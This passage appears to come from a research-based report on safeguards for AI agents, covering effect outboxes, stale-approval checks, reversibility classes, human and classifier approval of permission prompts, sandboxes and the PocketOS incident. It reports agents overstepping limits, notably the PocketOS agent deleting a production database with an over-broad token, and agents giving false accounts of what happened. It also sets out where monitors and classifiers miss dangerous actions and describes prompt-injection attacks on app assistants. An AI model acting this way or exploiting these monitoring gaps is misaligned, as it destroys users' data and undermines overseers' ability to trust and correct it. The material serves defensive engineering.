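YoloFS covers only files. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a queue for messages and other outward actions, called an effect outbox. Each entry records the destination, the content, the authority for the action and a unique key that prevents the program from sending it twice after a crash. Cordon also records which earlier results contributed to each later one. For example, an agent might read server logs that contain an access key, summarise them and draft a message to a team channel. Each step is reasonable by itself, and the summary may not reproduce the access key exactly,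 but Cordon can still trace the message back to the key and block the message before commit.

At commit, Cordon checks the file changes and queued messages together. If they pass, it applies the file changes and releases the approved messages. If they fail, it discards the file changes and cancels the messages still in the queue.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as per-tool rules and output filters, stopped 14 before commit, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. But the researchers built both the workflows and the rules, so the result shows that the mechanism works on the risks it was designed for. Even if the 45 had been a random sample of real risks, a perfect score would be consistent with Cordon missing up to about 6% of them.

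The rollback results are more informative because they compare Cordon with real tools. In 15 trials of scripted failures, Cordon undid the agent's changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could resume every time. Restoring files with Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 differences and never passed the resumption check, because Git didn't restore files it wasn't tracking. A more thorough Git cleanup passed the check in 12 of 15 trials but did not restore file permissions. Cordon slowed tasks mainly because they had to wait for approval. With every action approved in the test, mean task time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, or 23%.

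### Changes that a preview cannot reach

A program can preview or roll back only the changes that pass through it. YoloFS would have shown no file change when the PocketOS agent deleted the production database, because the deletion happened on the hosting company's servers. Chen and colleagues limit Cordon's guarantees in the same way. If a tool cannot describe its effects, Cordon either rejects it or records that the action crossed the boundary. The record helps investigators afterwards but does not restore anything.

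NaSh would close this gap by blocking generated code from the network unless the user allows access. The user must allow all of a command's calls to outside services or none. Once allowed, these calls happen immediately, and the shell has no general way to undo them.

Some systems don't allow a useful shadow copy. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a live Kubernetes cluster. An agent repairing it must see the real effect of one change before it can choose the next, so holding every change in a queue would stop the repair. A server-side dry run can check each request, but it cannot show whether the repaired service starts working.

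A mediated action can still trigger an unmediated one. When staff release a refund, the payment provider may email the customer a receipt that the shop's preview did not show and that nobody can unsend.

### When the preview goes out of date

A preview describes the world as it was when the program computed it. Suppose the shop's staff ask an agent to extend the returns period in a policy file from 30 days to 60:

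- At 10:00, the loop program reads version 17 of the file and shows staff the proposed new text.
- At 10:05, a manager approves it.
- At 10:08, a colleague adds a line that excludes gift cards, which makes the file version 18.
- At 10:10, the program writes the approved text, which it built from version 17, and the gift-card line disappears.

The manager approved a change to one number, but the commit also deleted a colleague's work. To prevent this, the program can store two things with the approval: a fingerprint of the approved text, h, and the version of the file in the preview, v. It commits only if

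h(text to write) = h(approved text) and v(now) = v(preview).

At 10:10 the current version is 18 and the previewed version is 17, so the program refuses and prepares a new preview that keeps the gift-card line. The fingerprint prevents a different failure, in which the agent submits new text under an old approval. Terraform similarly rejects a saved plan if its record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was made. It can miss a change that someone makes directly with the cloud provider, because that doesn't update the record.

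The check and the write must form one indivisible step, or the file can change between them. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this on a PostgreSQL database with 16 infrastructure operations, such as deleting an unused file or granting a role. When they forced a change into the gap between a separate check and the write, 45.5% of all trials ended in an unsafe write, the same as with no check. When changes arrived at random times, the rate with a separate check was at most 0.2%. Accidental unsafe writes are therefore rare, but an attacker who can time a change could exploit the gap.

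The version number must come from the program's own record. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when they used the program's record on the same proposals. Models sometimes write the wrong version number, and that number can happen to match the new version. In the returns-policy example, a model that had read version 17 but wrote "18" would pass the check at 10:10 and erase the gift-card line.

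Version checks also block harmless changes. If someone adds an audit note to a database record, its version rises even though the agent's action is still safe. Zheng and colleagues compared three guards on changes that did not affect safety:

| Guard | Commits only if | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Nothing in the system has changed | 100% |
| Version | This record has not changed | 80% |
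| Condition | The listed safety conditions still hold | 0% |

The 80% rate comes from the benchmark's design, in which four of the five kinds of harmless change raised the record's version. In practice, the rate depends on how often records change and how long approval takes. Suppose colleagues edit a file once an hour on average, at random times, and approval takes ten minutes. The probability of at least one edit before commit is 1 − e^(−1/6), or about 15%. If one version number covers a folder of 20 such files, the probability is 1 − e^(−20/6), or about 96%. Each version number should therefore cover only what the action depends on.

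The condition guard looks best in the table, but it only checks the conditions somebody listed. Zheng and colleagues also tried five dangers outside the list, such as an expired approval, and it let all five through. The version guard stopped the three that changed the record itself but missed the two that changed other records, for example by adding a reference to a file the agent was about to delete. Conditions suit routine operations with well-understood requirements. For a text that a person has read and approved, a version check is safer, because nobody can list everything the reader took into account.

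The message an agent receives after a block affects what it does next. In cases where no retry was safe, models retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and then read a possibly outdated copy. They retried 1.6% of the time when the message included the failed condition and its current value. These were small open models, and the guard would have blocked the retries anyway. Still, a clear explanation saves staff from reviewing the same bad request repeatedly.

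### What needs a preview

A preview is useful only if the user pays attention to it, and previewing every action would exhaust that attention. Claude Code's users already approve more than nine in ten permission prompts. Previews matter most for actions that nobody can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes by what it would take to recover from them. The examples below apply these classes to the shop.

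| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Act | Look up an order |
| R1, restorable | The agent writes back a saved earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Edit a private draft after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Book a courier with a fixed cancellation fee |
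| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Issue a refund that only the recipient can return |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would work | Never act without authorisation | Email a customer |

An action's class depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. Editing a file is R1 if the program has saved the old version, but not if that save failed. An action in a low class can still do serious harm before anyone reverses it, so operators need separate limits on severity.

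Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that connect agents to software. They rated 62% of the tools R0 and 21% R4. By default, their program asks for approval for tools rated R2 or higher, which is about a third of them. The labels are uncertain, however. One of the two researchers reviewed a sample with AI help. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the original labels, 67 were higher and 6 were lower, so the original labels may understate how hard recovery is.

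The researchers also replayed recorded agent runs against their approval rules. They could identify the action responsible for 29 of the successful attacks. Their rules would have stopped all 29 for approval, while a simple rule that asks before every write would have stopped 18. The other 11 would have been caught only because the researchers' rules treat web requests as a possible way to leak data. Across 1,209 harmless runs, their rules would have produced 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule. But the runs came from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody tested how the agents or their users would have responded to a prompt.

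Undoing an action can cause new damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the saved copy. This removed both the agent's mistake and the other person's work. A guard that restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit kept the later work but did not undo the mistake. Merging the versions removed the mistake and kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the conflict for a person to resolve.

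Gyawali and colleagues would build NaSh around undo instead of commit. Their "inverse overlay" applies changes to the real files immediately, so other programs can use them at once, and stores the old versions so the user can reverse a mistake days later. NaSh would compare version numbers to warn when a later operation had changed the same file. It would miss less direct conflicts, such as when undoing a package installation breaks something installed later that depends on it. This approach suits R1 actions, where early exposure does little harm. For R3 and R4 actions, the program needs to stop before making the change.

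Each tool in CoAgent, Lyu and colleagues' system for several agents working on the same resources, has three parts. "Prepare" saves the information needed to undo the action, "exec" performs the action, and "reverse" restores the earlier state. For a command that deletes a database, "prepare" saves the table structure and all the rows first, because the deletion destroys the information that "reverse" needs.

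CoAgent marks payments and outgoing mail as unrecoverable and holds them until every agent earlier in a fixed order has finished. This prevents a payment from going out based on information another agent is about to change. But nobody reviews the payment during the hold, so a payment to the wrong person would still go out. On ten workloads with conflicting agents, Lyu and colleagues report that CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, with correctness within 5%. Those results concern coordination between agents, so they don't show how reliably "reverse" repairs a harmful action.

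### Reads that need a preview

Preview modes usually let reads through because reads change nothing, but some reads cost money. If a cloud database charges $5 for each terabyte it scans, a query over 200 terabytes costs $1,000. Google's BigQuery offers a dry run that estimates how much data a query will scan, so a program can reject an expensive query before it starts.

Reads can also disclose data. To fetch a web page, an agent sends an address to somebody else's server, and the address can contain a customer's name or an access key. The server's owner has that information as soon as the request arrives. Secret leaks made up 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues found in confirmed incidents and demonstrated attacks. YoloFS asks for permission before an agent reads a sensitive path, since it cannot undo the read. Waghmare and Sufi place the check later, when data could leave.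 Once an agent has read any data, their program treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. For the refund agent, which reads customer records, that rule would hold every web request to an unapproved address.

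## Whether people catch dangerous actions in a preview

A preview holds an action until somebody releases it, so it prevents harm only if a person or a program rejects the dangerous action. Claude Code's permission prompts are previews of this kind, and users approve nearly all of them. Users may not be reading the prompts, or nearly all the commands may simply be harmless, and the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

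### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on whether people approve dangerous commands shown in permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it ran nothing dangerous, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also tested auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

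The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier alone stopped 800, and the testers alone stopped 6. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 16, but they caught only 6. The commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch, which made a person less useful as a second reviewer.

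Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rejection rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, not from following anyone as they tired. It is still consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because so many earlier ones were harmless.

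Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to justify making auto mode the default. It planted commands that were clearly dangerous, which were probably easier for a classifier to catch than the more ambiguous cases in real work. Anthropic had earlier measured a 17% miss rate on 52 real cases. That is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

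The miss rate depends partly on how many harmless actions the designers are willing to block. The classifier's fast first stage missed only 6.6% of the real cases but also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags, which cuts the false blocks to 0.4% but lets more dangerous actions through. Together, the two stages missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier against attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, cutting its miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. Nobody has published a new figure for the 52 real cases.

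The experiment's most serious limit is probably that the testers had no stake in the outcome, since they were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four studies that did not find it used experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine that did used online pieceworkers with no stake in the task. These studies concern people taking advice from an AI system, not approving its commands, but they suggest that the 13.6% figure may be too low for a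 developer guarding a live database.

Anthropic's data from real use partly addresses this objection. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those where users approved actions manually contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, perhaps using different modes for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

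### Developers' attention to their own agents

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) independently surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Developers who carefully review most or all of the code their agent writes were about as likely to do this (61%) as the rest (67%), and the gap could easily be chance. Those who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who did not (43%). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little support to the idea that warnings alone would fix the problem, though it doesn't show that awareness makes anyone careless.

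Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents probably overstated their care in both answers. 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People seem to give most of their attention to requests that look dangerous, so a harmful command that looks routine would get the least scrutiny.

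*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands.

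Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient, the amount or the data involved. Participants only had to supervise. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so they had reason to expect trouble, whereas Anthropic's testers met one bad command among many good ones. Some overreach is also less dangerous than the rest. Only 12% of Yan's participants blocked an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but 79% blocked a public post announcing that the user was travelling. People can do far better than 13.6% in favourable conditions, although these participants still let through two in five unrequested actions.

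### Fewer and larger previews

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, according to Anthropic. People may read plans because they are rarer and larger decisions. If so, that is a reason to replace many separate prompts with one preview of the whole job.

The comparison doesn't prove this, because developers may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking the design or wanting a different library. Rejecting a plan is also easy, since no work has started. Nobody planted dangerous steps in the plans, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans users would approve. A fair test would put the same harmful step into a plan for some users and a single prompt for others.

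Yan's experiment offers some evidence against simply cutting the number of prompts. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than those who saw all 18 prompts. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts on average, but blocked only 40%. They had mostly chosen "ask me" as their rule, and approved two-thirds of the overreach when the assistant asked. Eighteen prompts are too few to produce much fatigue, so this is a weak test of whether cutting hundreds of prompts to a handful would help. It does show that people don't automatically use the attention freed by fewer prompts to reject more.

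In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 55% of developers said that large or multi-file changes were hard to review. One big preview is better than many small ones only if the reader can understand it.

### What a preview should show

Most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as the least informative design. Plans and diffs, which list the exact lines a change would add and remove, are the most informative.

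*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing the approver a command's effects as well as its text, since the text can hide what the command does. Its system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed container without network access, records what changed, and gives a second model a short summary of the changes. If that model rejects the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state.

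The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| What the approving model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
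| The same, plus effects observed by running the command | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The approver treated everything as suspicious when it saw predicted effects, but could distinguish the two tools when it saw observed effects. For human reviewers, the false alarms in the last column may matter more than the harm column, because false alarms teach people to approve actions without checking them.

The same tasks show a weakness that the classifier's 89% doesn't reflect. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, because the danger was in the tool rather than the text of the command. The researchers used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so this result doesn't measure Anthropic's product as sold. But any reviewer that reads only the command has the same weakness.

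People may not gain as much from seeing the effects. When the researchers gave the summaries to a weaker model, it blocked far fewer safe twins but let through slightly more harm than before. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested human reviewers with a clearer display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The reviewers found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A better preview may therefore be necessary for good review but not sufficient.

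Even so, the known failures indicate that a preview should take its description of an action's effect from the system that computed it, because the agent's own account is unreliable. In 11% of the file-misuse reports where Zhong and colleagues could establish the agent's reaction, the agent made false claims about what had happened. Anthropic removes Claude's messages from the classifier's input so that Claude's arguments cannot lead it to approve an action. When engineers restored those messages and the tools' outputs, the classifier did worse on the overreach cases. People can presumably be persuaded too, so the preview should put any explanation from the agent below the computed effect and label it as the agent's.

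The preview should also show the scope of the action next to the user's request. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

Finally, the reader needs to know whether anyone can undo the action. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state this and name the recovery method. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the files, 40% involved permanent loss. For the shop's refund agent, the three items might look like this:

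| Item | What staff see | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Effect, from the shop's own records | £40 to M. Shah, bringing refunds on this order to £80 of the £40 paid | A second refund for the same order |
| Scope, beside the request | Refund is for order 4417; the customer's message names order 4471 | A misread order number |
| Reversibility | Only the recipient can return the money | Approving now in the belief that staff can cancel later |

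A prompt reading "issue refund, order 4417, £40.00" would show none of these mistakes. The preview also has to leave out detail. Caper's summaries had a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record of what the command did.

### Keeping people for high-stakes changes

Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The recommendation is consistent with the experiment, which measured people clicking through routine prompts in somebody else's project. An owner reviewing one planned change to a live database has information that the classifier cannot have, such as whether customers still depend on an old table or what "clean up" was supposed to cover.

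The value of the review depends on how careful the reviewer is. Suppose the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions. If the reviewer catches 5% of those, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught the classifier's misses, about 16% of dangerous actions still get through. If the reviewer catches 60%, about 7% do. An operator can't expect a reviewer to catch 60% when checking hundreds of prompts a day, but a reviewer who checks only three may manage it. The classifier should therefore screen every action, and people should review the few that are damaging and hard to undo, whether or not the classifier flags them.

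*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that automation leaves people least prepared for rare events and situations that demand deep familiarity, which is where oversight matters most. For example, a manager who sees only two held refunds a month may have forgotten what a normal refund looks like.

Operators can measure how often staff catch dangerous actions in a preview. Airport security does this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screener reacts. Every week or two, the shop's loop program could place an invented refund to the wrong customer among the real ones. It would send no money if staff approved it. If staff approve most of these refunds, the shop should stop counting their approval as a safeguard and put a hard limit on how much the agent can refund.

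## Isolating components before anything fails

A hard limit on refunds protects the shop even when nobody reads the previews. Isolation boundaries have the same advantage, because engineers set them up before anything goes wrong and they hold whether or not anyone has noticed a failure.

### Bulkheads, cells and shuffle sharding

A bulkhead, named after the walls between a ship's compartments, divides a resource that several software components would otherwise share. Suppose the shop's loop program can keep 20 tool calls open at once, and the payment provider has stopped answering, so each refund call hangs for 30 seconds before timing out. If a refund request arrives every second, hung refunds fill all 20 places within 20 seconds, and the agent can no longer look up an account or send an email. A circuit breaker would react too late, because the first timeout comes 10 seconds after the places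 run out. Limiting refunds to 5 places keeps 15 for the other tools, but on a busy day refunds may queue while other places stand empty.

A cell is a complete copy of a service, with its own servers and data, that handles only some of the customers. A fault in one cell affects only those customers. AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) warns that cells can fail together if requests in one cell need something from another. It also warns that if finding a customer's cell requires a complicated service, that service becomes the new weak point.

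*Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*, by Colm MacCárthaigh in the Amazon Builders' Library, describes a way to limit the damage further with the same servers. If all customers share eight servers, one customer whose requests crash any server that handles them can bring down all eight, because the requests move from each crashed server to the next. Dividing the servers into four fixed pairs limits the crashes to that customer's pair, but all the customers assigned to that pair, 25% of the total, lose service.

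Shuffle sharding assigns customers to every possible pair instead of four fixed ones. Eight workers form

8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs.

The troublesome customer still crashes two workers, but only customers with exactly the same pair lose both. If the operator spreads customers evenly across the 28 possible pairs, about 3.6% of them share that pair. Another 12 pairs contain only one of the crashed workers, and 15 contain neither.

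| Customers left with | Four fixed pairs | All 28 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No working worker | 25% | 3.6% |
| One working worker | 0% | 42.9% |
| Two working workers | 75% | 53.6% |

The 42.9% keep their service only if their software retries failed requests on the other worker and the surviving workers have spare capacity for those retries. Each worker normally carries half the traffic of 7 pairs, or 3.5 pairs' worth. After the crash, each survivor carries all the traffic of 2 pairs and half the traffic of 5, or 4.5 pairs' worth, an increase of 29%.

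The protection grows quickly with the number of workers. Amazon's Route 53, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, has 2,048 virtual servers and assigns four to each customer's domain. That gives about 730 billion combinations, enough for Amazon to ensure that no two domains share more than two servers. However, shuffle sharding contains only faults that arrive with a particular customer's traffic, so a bad update that reaches all the workers at once still cuts off service to every customer.

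### Boundaries an AI system can draw

An agent needs more kinds of boundary than a web server, because it runs code, holds credentials and remembers what it has read.

| Boundary | What enforces it | Failure it contains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process and machine | The operating system or a virtual machine | Harmful code that the agent runs | Slower start-up and file access |
| Network | A firewall or proxy outside the agent | Data sent to strangers, and calls to unrelated systems | A list of permitted destinations that staff must maintain |
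| Credentials | The service that checks each token | A valid login put to the wrong use | More tokens to issue, renew and cancel |
| Data and memory | Separate stores with separate permissions | One task's secrets or false notes turning up in another | Users have to repeat information |
| Quotas | Limits on computing time, calls and spending | Runaway loops and bills | Large legitimate jobs stop halfway |
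| Test and production | Separate accounts, databases and tokens | Experiments that damage live data | Duplicate systems that drift apart |

Process boundaries vary in strength. Programs open files and network connections by sending requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A container limits what a program can see, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a kernel bug can give code in one container control of the whole machine. The tool gVisor puts another program between the container and the kernel to filter these requests. A microVM gives the agent its own small kernel inside a virtual machine, so harmful code that took over that kernel would still have to break out of the virtual machine. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, notes that AWS runs untrusted code in microVMs. It also cautions that a sandbox's security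 depends on its implementation as well as its design.

These sandboxes barely slow an agent that spends most of its time waiting for the model. According to *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare agents, gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so one connection per response adds at most 1%. Sequential file reads take about 20% to 40% longer, which matters more for a coding agent whose build reads thousands of files.

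*Sandlock* (2026) argues that setting up a container or microVM is excessive for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds. Its sandbox uses ordinary Linux restrictions and is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds. That suits short scripts, but the sandbox shares the machine's kernel, so for code that a stranger may have written, stronger isolation is usually worth a slower start.

Sandlock's network rules can also allow some requests to a server and block others, for example by letting an agent read orders but not delete them. This works only if the server uses different addresses or request types for different operations.

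A limit on an agent's credentials holds even if the agent escapes its sandbox, because the service that accepts those credentials enforces it. For instance, a payment provider could issue a refund agent a token that allows refunds of up to £50 each. But operators can only restrict tokens in the ways that the service supports.

Quotas need a planned response for when the system reaches them, such as passing further requests to staff. Without one, the quota itself could crash the program.

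Separating test from production has to include the credentials, because an agent working on a test system can still act on production if it has access to a production token.

### Three weak boundaries at PocketOS

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database on 24 April 2026 got past three boundaries that should have stopped it. Its token gave it too much access, a task in the test environment could reach production, and the backups were deleted along with the data. Railway, the hosting company, has confirmed parts of the founder's account and disputes others. Crane wrote that account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, before the data was recovered, and Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

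| Point | Crane's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Created to manage web domains. Railway offered no way to narrow a token and gave no warning. | It had access to the whole account. Narrower tokens existed, but the process didn't make the choice obvious. |
| Deletion | One request, with no confirmation step | Confirmed. Deletion was immediate, although the same action in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. |
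| Backups | Stored on the deleted volume. The newest usable copy was three months old. | The request also deleted the backups, which made them look unavailable. Railway kept further copies off-site. |
| Recovery | No answer after 30 hours | All data recovered |

Both sides may be partly right about the token. Abdelwahab lists four kinds. Three cover an account, a workspace or a single project, and the fourth is for outside apps, with permissions the user grants individually. As he describes them, the first three allow the same operations and differ only in where they apply. So even if PocketOS had chosen the narrowest of these, a token for the live project might still have been able to delete its database. Crane wants tokens that permit only certain operations, which would make it possible to block deletion.

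The test environment gave no protection because the token worked everywhere. Filtering network traffic by address would not have helped much either, because the deletion went to a general-purpose address, with the name of the operation inside the request. A filter would have had to read the request or block the address completely.

The agent's request did not delete Railway's off-site copies. A backup protects against a faulty agent only if the agent lacks the credentials to delete it.

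According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), volume deletions through the API can now be reversed for 48 hours, as they already could in the dashboard. Abdelwahab says Railway also delays the deletion of backups and will review how it presents the choice of token. The delay makes a mistaken deletion recoverable but doesn't limit what a token can access. If an agent deletes a volume at 4 p.m. on a Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, 65 hours have passed and the 48-hour window has closed. The delay also doesn't apply when an agent overwrites the data without deleting the volume.

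Railway recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens for projects the user selects and stores none on the user's machine. An agent that finds another token on the machine can still bypass the server, much as the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's safer routes. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in claiming that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

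### IsolateGPT: a separate model for each app

The PocketOS agent could use anything it found on the machine. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for assistants that use apps from outside developers. The system gives each component only what its part of the task requires. In an ordinary assistant, one model reads the descriptions and data of every app together, so text from one app can change how the model uses another.

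IsolateGPT puts each app in a separate process, called a spoke, with its own model instance and memory. A central process, the hub, carries every message between spokes. The operating system limits each process's computing time, memory and file sizes, and an app can send network requests only to its own domain. If a user asks the assistant to email a report from a cloud drive, the system works as follows:

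1. The hub's planning model decides that the email app should handle the request and may need the drive app.
2. With the user's permission, the hub gives the email spoke the request and any stored data it needs.
3. The email spoke's model finds that it lacks the file. It asks the hub for a function, such as fetching a file, without learning which apps are installed.
4. The hub replies with the format for the request and a temporary identifier for the drive spoke.
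5. The email spoke fills in the request. The hub shows it to the user, with a warning if the exchange was not part of the hub's own plan, and passes it on once the user agrees.
6. The file returns by the same route, again with the user's consent. The user must also approve the email before the app sends it.

Conventional code, not a language model, passes the messages in steps 2 to 6, so even if a malicious email misleads the email spoke's model, it cannot make the hub's message handler skip a check.

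Some of the protection does not depend on the user. In one test, a malicious ride-hailing app instructed the assistant to add $10 to a rival's fares. The ordinary assistant did so, but in IsolateGPT the instruction never reached the model handling the rival's app, so the fares stayed correct.

Isolation can also prevent accidents. An ordinary assistant booked a doctor's appointment for a user and later passed his history of heart surgery to a flight-booking app that requested personal information. In the same situation, IsolateGPT prompted the user for permission before sharing the data. He refused and then had to type in his booking details by hand.

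The researchers ran 1,598 attacks on both systems. On the ordinary assistant, 20.2% succeeded. On IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission prompt, all with warnings, so even a user who approved everything would have let through at most 7.6%. The researchers assumed that users would refuse requests with warnings, which is doubtful given how users have responded to other permission prompts. The design also does not protect an app from attacks on itself. For example, a malicious email could still make the email app misuse the mailbox, except for actions that need approval.

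IsolateGPT was as accurate as the ordinary assistant on tasks that used apps, but slower:

| Type of request | Requests | Ordinary assistant | IsolateGPT | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Apps exchanging data | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

In the researchers' tests, IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the time taken for about three-quarters of requests. But 42 of the 103 requests used no app and so had little need of isolation. Where apps had to exchange data, isolation doubled the time, even though the test granted all permissions automatically and left out the time a person would take to answer. On a sample of requests, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run.

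Nearly all the extra time was spent on planning and retrieving memory in the hub and the spokes. Better sandboxing would therefore save little time compared with faster models and fewer planning steps. The absolute times are out of date because the tests used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and started every spoke from scratch. But any design that adds a model call for each app will have a similar overhead.

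### Gaps in the research

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on isolating agents. It distinguishes five boundaries, between the agent and its users, its tools, the execution of its actions, other agents and the outside environment. It classifies each failure by the first boundary that broke. By that rule, the PocketOS deletion was an execution failure, because the agent ran a command with a credential from outside its task.

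Researchers have fairly mature benchmarks for attacks through user messages and through outside content such as web pages. According to Jing and colleagues, researchers have studied four other areas less systematically: checks on actions before they run, isolation between agents, recovery from corrupted memory, and failures that cross several boundaries. Serious failures often cross more than one boundary, but many benchmarks test only one at a time.

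The survey was not exhaustive, and it acknowledges that sorting papers by boundary takes judgement. The gap it describes still matters for anyone deciding what to isolate, because the best-tested boundaries concern attackers and the PocketOS incident didn't involve one. The case for narrow tokens and separate test systems rests more on incidents and engineering experience than on controlled experiments with agents.

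### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors. A machine-learning model scores each request for signs that it comes from a bot, and site owners can block requests with bad scores. The model reads a "feature file" that lists the traits it should consider. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine on its network. Cloudflare (2025) has published a detailed account of how one bad file disrupted general web traffic:

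1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the feature file didn't specify which part of the database to read, so it began to return duplicate rows.
2. The duplicates pushed the file past 200 features. The bot-detection module had a fixed limit of 200 to control its use of memory, and normally used about 60.
3. The module had no planned response to an oversized file. On the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software, the program crashed and visitors saw error pages.
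4. Cloudflare's data store and its login service for other companies' applications depended on the same software and failed too. So did Turnstile, its test for telling people from bots. Cloudflare's own dashboard used Turnstile on its login page, so most customers could not log in to change their settings.

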